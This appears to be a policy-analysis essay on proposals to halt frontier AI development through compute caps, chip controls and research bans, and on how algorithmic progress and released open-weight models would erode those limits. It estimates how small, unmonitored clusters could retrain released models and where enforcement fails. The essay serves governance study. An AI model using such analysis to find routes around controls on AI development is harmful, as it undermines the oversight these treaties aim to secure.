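| OpenAI's proposal | How far AI may exceed human ability | Neither of its two principles mentions them |
| Draft SAFE AI Act | Conduct of AI developers and growth in capabilities | Little direct effect on copies people already have |

A moratorium on AI chips is easier to verify than limits on training, because chip factories are much harder to hide than data centres. But it would leave existing chips in place, including those Cursor used to train Composer 2. Scher and colleagues considered relying only on controls over new production, but rejected this because the danger comes from the total number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the world's supply. A moratorium would be more useful as an addition to their plan, since it would stop the stock of chips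 from growing.

One draft treaty for a global compute cap uses the same 10²⁴ FLOP limit as the MIRI draft, but it forbids possessing and using models above the limit as well as training them. DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2, GLM-5 and gpt-oss-120b are all above it. The treaty would therefore ban models that have already been released, though it could never be enforced against every private copy.

OpenAI's proposal would let AI keep improving under conditions, so it is not a halt. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman describe limits on AI capability as a way to preserve human control. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want AI labs to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control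 of the future*, quotes the two principles and dismisses them as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

That is a little harsh, because the second principle could be demanding if outsiders judged the safeguards, especially for open-weight developers, whose users can remove the safeguards. In a separate policy post, OpenAI predicts that open models will increasingly approach today's frontier and become widely available, and asks for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Standards that applied only to the companies that agreed to them would not restrain someone retraining K3.

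Perplexity, the measure OpenAI suggested, would also be a poor guide to such retraining. It measures how well a model predicts text, and reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming without improving those predictions. A limit on perplexity could therefore miss the kind of training that produced R1.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft in the US Congress. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Liability might discourage American companies from publishing weights, but evaluators inside those companies could not see what someone in another country was doing with a downloaded copy. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start. At the recent pace,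 the best open-weight model would gain about 20 points on Epoch's index in that time.

### Cost, surveillance and countries that stay out

Scher and colleagues concede that the MIRI plan would give up useful AI, end the American lead in the technology, and hurt industry and financial markets. They reply that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 percent, and that governments tolerate no comparable risk from nuclear power. This argument is persuasive only to someone who thinks the risk is near that size. A person who puts it at one in a million could reasonably prefer to have the medicines that AI might help produce.

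Released models somewhat reduce what countries would give up under the plan. Every country could keep running K3 and V4, and no foreign company could withdraw them. The draft also allows research on particular applications, such as drug discovery. A country with no AI industry of its own would lose future improvements but keep a very capable model at little cost.

Some people object that the plan would give governments dangerous powers. Officials would track chips, question researchers and inspect private data centres, and police might run sting operations against chip smugglers. Scher and colleagues agree that a government could abuse these powers, but they argue that the alternative is worse, because one to ten people might control a superintelligence. They also point out that the United States already inspects nuclear plants, restricts exports and conducts extensive surveillance. As safeguards,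 they suggest narrow legal powers and international oversight.

The existing powers show that such controls are possible, but not that adding more would be safe. A government that wanted to silence its critics could misuse a list of AI researchers and their employers. Still, the draft is less intrusive than a ban on possession would be. It leaves small clusters unmonitored and would not require anyone to search private drives for copies of K3.

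Countries that refuse to join may be the hardest problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States halted, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China halted too, but without wider enforcement, they think the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. To encourage other countries to join, they propose letting members buy AI chips and use them under supervision, while barring outsiders from buying the chips or the machines that make them. They expect that the United States and China together could persuade nearly every other country to join.

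Released weights make this harder, because a country outside the agreement could start with K3 instead of training its own base model. It would then need only enough chips to improve K3. Chip controls would limit what the country could do, but they would have to begin before it had built up a large stock of chips.

A member could also break the agreement openly. At the assumed speed, a government that took over a site with 100,000 H100s could repeat Cursor's work on Composer 2 in about two days. To prevent this, Scher and colleagues considered having the world's AI chips destroyed, after which a rule-breaker might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided the benefits of running existing models were worth the risk, provided that inspections were strong and other governments were willing to act. A country that wanted to leave lawfully would have to give a year's notice and surrender or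 disable its large clusters, so it would keep its copies of K3 but lose the hardware needed to retrain them.

The draft would allow members, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb a facility developing superintelligence, even in a country that had never joined. Members would promise not to retaliate for a justified attack, but that promise would not bind a non-member. The threat might deter a small country with one data centre, but attacking a country with nuclear weapons could start the kind of war that the agreement was partly meant to avoid. MIRI acknowledges that governments lack the political will for such a treaty today, and suggests that they begin with smaller steps, such as tracking chips and notifying each other of major training runs.

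## How better algorithms would weaken the limits

The MIRI draft sets its limits in FLOP, but researchers keep finding ways to train a better model with the same computation. They may design a network that learns faster, choose better training text, or find a new way to reward good answers. If they kept doing this during a halt, training runs too small to worry about today could eventually produce dangerous models.

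Released models add to the problem. Someone who invents a better post-training method can apply it to Kimi K3 straight away, because Moonshot has already paid for the pre-training.

### How fast methods have improved

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, used data on hundreds of past models to estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Scher and colleagues rely on this estimate and round it to three.

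The average includes some jumps. The same study attributed a 7.2-fold saving to the transformer, a network design from 2017 that nearly all language models now use. That equals almost two years of progress at the average rate. Scher and colleagues worry that such jumps could undermine a halt with little warning, whereas steady progress would give governments time to react.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) later estimated a higher gain, of about sixfold a year, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They put the results of many benchmarks on one scale so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They considered their estimate broadly consistent with earlier work. It may be higher partly because post-training raises benchmark scores more than it improves the prediction of text.

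Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic says most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), the company now recommends that regulators lower their threshold for large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, because the higher figure misses some capable models.

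Algorithmic progress may also be speeding up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for how well 13 of its models predict a fixed set of text. The prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. More chips and more data also reduce the error, and the text came from OpenAI's own code, so the figures do not measure algorithmic progress directly. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* notes that general capability scores have not accelerated as much.

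### How long a fixed limit lasts

If methods improve by a factor of g each year, the time until a run needs only one part in F of today's computation is:

Years = log F ÷ log g

The draft lets anyone use up to 10²² FLOP without approval. Once algorithms become 100 times as efficient, a run of that size would match a run of 10²⁴ FLOP today. That would take about 4.2 years (log 100 ÷ log 3) if efficiency triples each year, or 2.6 years if it grows sixfold each year.

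The same formula applies to hardware. One H100 could do the work of today's sixteen once methods were 16 times as efficient.

| Gain per year | 10²² FLOP matches today's 10²⁴ | One H100 matches today's sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 years | 6.8 years |
| 2-fold | 6.6 years | 4 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then in 3.5 to 4.6 years a single home computer, with a third to a tenth of an H100's capacity, could do work that takes sixteen H100s today. Governments could not then hold what people can do on unmonitored computers to today's level without inspecting homes.

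These figures hold only if progress continues at a constant rate, new methods work as well in small runs as in large ones, people outside the big laboratories can obtain those methods, and dangerous abilities improve at the average rate. None of these conditions is certain, and a halt would probably slow progress.

A model equal to one trained today with 10²⁴ FLOP would also not be very alarming, because DeepSeek used almost ten times that much to pre-train V4-Pro. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, matching V4-Pro's pre-training with 10²² FLOP would take 6.3 years. At six times a year, it would take 3.8 years. Matching a 10²⁶ FLOP run, which is more compute than most of the 2026 Claude models used, would take 8.4 years at the slower rate and 5.1 at the faster one.

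Some people think there is much less time. The opening post of *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, calls Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computation, and suggests that unmonitored chips may soon be enough for a dangerous model, if they aren't already. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" Claude models need not include the strongest ones. Nesov guesses that a model at the level of Fable 5.0 would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP, even with the better methods found in 2026.

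If that is right, sixteen H100s would need about 200 years to train such a model with today's methods, so the disclosure is no reason to think that compute limits have already failed. It does suggest that they would not last as long as people had assumed, as another reply in the thread concludes.

### Why released models get there sooner

The calculations so far are for models trained from scratch. Someone who starts from V4-Pro already has the result of nearly 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training and only needs a method for the next step.

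Further training after pre-training can make a model much more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index compiled by Anthropic. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 scored only 137 on the same index, although its pre-training was better than o3's. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical pre-training results and scored 130, 133 and 140, according to Radar Digital.

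Released models have already had reasoning training, so nobody can get that gain from them again. How much new methods could still add is a matter of opinion. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*) find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing pre-trained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They don't estimate how much computation this would take, and they presumably mean the leading companies' best models, which are stronger than K3.

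The limit on further training would weaken too. Cursor probably used about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to turn Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2, 180 times what the draft allows. If post-training methods became three times as efficient each year, a lawful run could achieve the same result after 4.7 years. If they became six times as efficient each year, it could do so after 2.9 years. Nobody has measured the rate for post-training well enough to say which figure is closer.

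However, only some new methods help the owner of a released model. A better network design doesn't help with K3, whose design is fixed, and neither does a more efficient way to pre-train. Using either would mean training a new model from scratch, to which the stricter calculation above applies.

### Progress that depends on large runs

The annual rates come from a period when developers were rapidly increasing the size of their training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tests how much of the progress depended on that growth.

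They first removed recent improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7 over an LSTM, the type of network that preceded the transformer, but the actual total was 7.9.

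In experiments with transformers and LSTMs of various sizes, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding level. By extrapolation, the gap was about 77 times at the scale of 2017's models. The gap grew because the same transformer design benefited more from additional computation than the LSTM did.

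The total gain since 2012, extrapolated to the paper's figure of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP for a notable model of 2023, was about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The 2024 study had found a 22,000-fold gain. The transformer and a better rule for dividing computation between model size and training text accounted for 88 percent of the 3,360-fold gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both bring larger gains in larger training runs.

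A halt would slow algorithmic progress in two ways. First, some of the measured progress came from using existing ideas on more chips, and that progress would stop when training runs stopped growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* likewise finds that the apparent gains would have been much smaller without the growth in computation. Second, researchers would find it harder to discover methods that pay off only in large runs. These methods look useless in small runs, so a group with sixteen chips might try one as important as the transformer and discard it.

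Tom Davidson, who studies whether AI could rapidly improve itself on a fixed number of chips, thinks growth in computation inflates measured algorithmic progress only slightly. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that AI companies probably measure this progress every few months, and computation grows little in that time. Even in an example with invented numbers and a full year between models, a measured threefold gain becomes 2.5-fold once computation is held constant. At 2.5-fold a year, better algorithms would take five years instead of 4.2 to weaken the limits 100-fold.

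The draft halt would reduce computation rather than hold it constant, cutting the largest new runs from around 10²⁶ FLOP to 10²⁴. Methods that companies had tuned for the larger size might then lose some of their value. Small runs could still do harm, because the transformer's big advantage is already present at 10²² FLOP.

The evidence from Gundlach and colleagues also has serious gaps. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as K2 has active, so the figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. An online critique, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists many methods from DeepSeek-V3, R1 and Kimi K2 that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test. Their experiments also didn't cover better data, and they left reinforcement learning out of the study altogether, although they cite an estimate that reasoning training was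 worth a tenfold increase in pre-training.

Those omissions matter most for released models, because R1's reasoning training cost only about 5 percent as much as V3. The dependence on scale is a fairly good reason to expect slower progress in training from scratch during a halt, but a much weaker reason to expect that nobody will find a cheap way to improve K3.

### The case for restricting research

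Governments could respond to better algorithms by lowering the limits. Heim and Koessler give rising efficiency as a reason to lower a compute threshold over time, although they would raise it if the models it covered proved fairly safe. Their threshold is for deciding which models regulators should examine, and a mistake about that is easier to correct than a mistake about what to ban. If efficiency triples each year, the draft's limit of sixteen H100s would have to fall below two within two years, and small clusters are the hardest to find.

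Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict the research itself. They call this controversial and normally a bad idea, but argue that limiting computation alone would leave progress in algorithms unrestricted. They also worry about entirely different approaches to AI, which might need far fewer chips than today's neural networks.

Larsen and colleagues add that unused progress accumulates. If researchers made their methods three times as efficient each year while obeying a cap on training, after three years they would have methods 27 times as efficient as those in use. A leak would give these methods to everyone, and a company that broke the rules could quickly make up much of the lost time. Larsen and colleagues still think a cap without research limits would be worthwhile, because the delay has value even if faster progress follows.

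The MIRI draft would forbid members to fund, teach or publish the research it bans. To enforce this, officials could track where AI researchers work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

### Openness, free speech and enforcement

Open publication lets other scientists check results and allows people outside a few rich companies to contribute. Some supporters of a slowdown would keep it. Plan A, a proposal discussed in the LessWrong thread, would require developers to publish their algorithmic advances and governments to monitor every cluster large enough to use them. Nobody could build up a secret lead in methods, and inspectors would know what to look for. But the plan works only while dangerous training needs large clusters, and publishing every advance shortens that period, so the plan would suit a pause of a year or two better than one of decades.

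US law is unsettled on how far the government can restrict technical knowledge. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979, the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case as moot, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates the right to free speech. A ban on AI research would be harder to defend than the nuclear rule, because the mathematics behind AI has thousands of ordinary uses and most of it is already in textbooks.

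Scher and colleagues mention other precedents. American officials can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, and until 1996 the government used arms-export rules to restrict encryption. The encryption example is not very encouraging, since almost every phone now has strong encryption. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with DNA, but they were a small group and did not have billions of dollars at stake.

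Enforcement looks most feasible among leading researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier work. About 70,000 people attend the main conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. Governments could keep in touch with the 5,000 company researchers, but not with the millions who know the basics. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret project, but admit that the agencies might miss a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers.

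Tracking researchers will also become less useful as AI does more of the research. GLM-5.2 can already improve training programs, and a freeze would leave it in use. An agency that tracked all 5,000 researchers could still miss a competent programmer running a hundred copies of a released model. But that programmer would have trouble testing the results without many chips, so the limits on hardware and research support each other.

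An imperfect research ban would still help. If it slowed algorithmic progress from threefold a year to 1.5-fold, the 100-fold weakening would take more than 11 years instead of four. Most researchers want legal, well-paid work, and losing funding, conferences and journals would probably slow the field a good deal even if some people carried on in secret.

### Published methods and published weights

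A published method is even harder to withdraw than published weights. K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, while a training method may fit in a few pages or in someone's memory. If every copy of a paper disappeared, someone could still rediscover the method, whereas replacing K3 would take another huge training run.

Released weights are more useful than published training methods to someone with little hardware. Three servers are enough to run K3, but using a training method requires training a model. DeepSeek published how it made R1, and a group with sixteen H100s would still need a little over a year to repeat the work. A halt can therefore limit the use of published methods by controlling chips, as long as training doesn't come to need so few chips that the controls fail.

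The released models also use many published methods already, so K3's owner cannot gain much by applying them again. Other methods may still be unused, but the overlap Gundlach and colleagues found suggests that combining them would yield less than their separate results imply.

The leading companies keep some of their best methods private. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A halt that began now could still slow the spread of those methods, although the people who know them might change employers or tell others.

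The MIRI draft restricts papers on training but not the release of a closed model's weights, even though restricting the release matters more. A paper on how Anthropic trained Mythos would be useful mainly to people with thousands of chips, whom inspectors have a good chance of finding, but anyone with a few servers could use the weights the day they were released.
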